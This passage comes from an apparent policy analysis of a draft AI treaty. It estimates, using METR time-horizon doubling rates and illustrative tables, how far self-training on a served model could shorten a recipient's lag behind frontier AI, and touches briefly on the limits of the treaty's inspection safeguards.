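The draft treaty has a related difficulty because it requires a developer to submit all its training data before starting any run above 10^22 operations. With reinforcement learning, the developer could submit the problems, the checker and the starting weights, but the rollouts wouldn't exist yet. The rule would have to accept the program that generates the data in place of the data. Baker and colleagues mention this way of showing where synthetic data came from, and note that inspectors may then need to audit the program as well.

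The random order is one of several safeguards. Without it, inspectors could still check that the declared work accounts for all the computing power a data center used, and staff could still report violations. But these methods are designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and many of the technical ones still need years of development. They might eventually detect a training run like R1's, but a project the size of Goedel-Prover would be far below the scale they cover.

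### A lag of six or twelve months

To make up for a delay, self-training would have to improve an older model as much as the frontier advances during that delay. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If progress continued at that rate, the frontier's task length after *m* months would be 2^(*m*/3.6) times its starting length, or about three times after six months and ten times after twelve.

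Suppose a single round of self-training lengthens the tasks a served model can complete. The table below converts that one-time gain into months of frontier progress, using figures meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

| Increase in task length | Equivalent progress | Six-month lag becomes | Twelve-month lag becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 3.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 8.4 months |
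| 3 times | 5.7 months | 0.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months ahead | No lag |

A threefold gain would almost cancel the shorter delay but only about half of the longer one. Most self-training experiments report test scores, which don't convert directly into task lengths, so it's hard to say which row is realistic.

Better reliability alone could produce a large gain on this measure. Raising a model's success rate per step from 70% to 95% would lengthen the tasks it completes half the time from about two steps to 13. That is roughly a sevenfold increase, equivalent to ten months of progress. But a served model has normally been through reinforcement learning, so its developer has probably achieved much of this gain before the recipient gets access.

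The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, though the task lengths were much less certain. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the difference after twelve months would be between about eight and thirteen times.

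It is more doubtful whether the tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation.

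Slower progress at the frontier would make self-training more valuable to a recipient. If useful task length doubled every 7.2 months, a single doubling from self-training would overcome a six-month lag.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Self-training works best where a program can check the answers, so the arithmetic applies mainly to tasks where both the frontier and the recipient can improve fastest.

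A one-off gain shortens the recipient's lag behind the frontier, but the lag would then grow by a month every month if the recipient never got another model. If the agreement regularly supplied newer models, the recipient might be able to repeat the gain on each one and keep its lag permanently shorter.

Repeated gains on the same model could have a much larger effect, depending on how quickly they came and whether they shrank. Suppose each round takes three months:

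- If every round multiplied task length by 1.5, the recipient would improve about fivefold in a year. The frontier would improve tenfold, so the recipient would still fall further behind.
- If every round doubled task length, the recipient would improve 16-fold in a year. It would close a six-month lag in two and a half years and a twelve-month lag in five.
- If the first round doubled task length and each later gain was half as large (50%, then 25%, and so on), the total would never reach fivefold. All the rounds together would be worth about eight months of frontier progress, and the frontier would keep moving in the meantime.

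The experiments with repeated rounds mostly look like the third case. Strozzi's second round of STaR added much less than the first, and in *Mind the Gap* the benefit of self-judgment almost vanished after two or three rounds. Formal mathematics is the most likely exception, because a recipient with an exact checker and a steady supply of suitable new problems might keep improving for longer. But the frontier developers can run the same loops on stronger models with more chips, and the 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever they gain from this.
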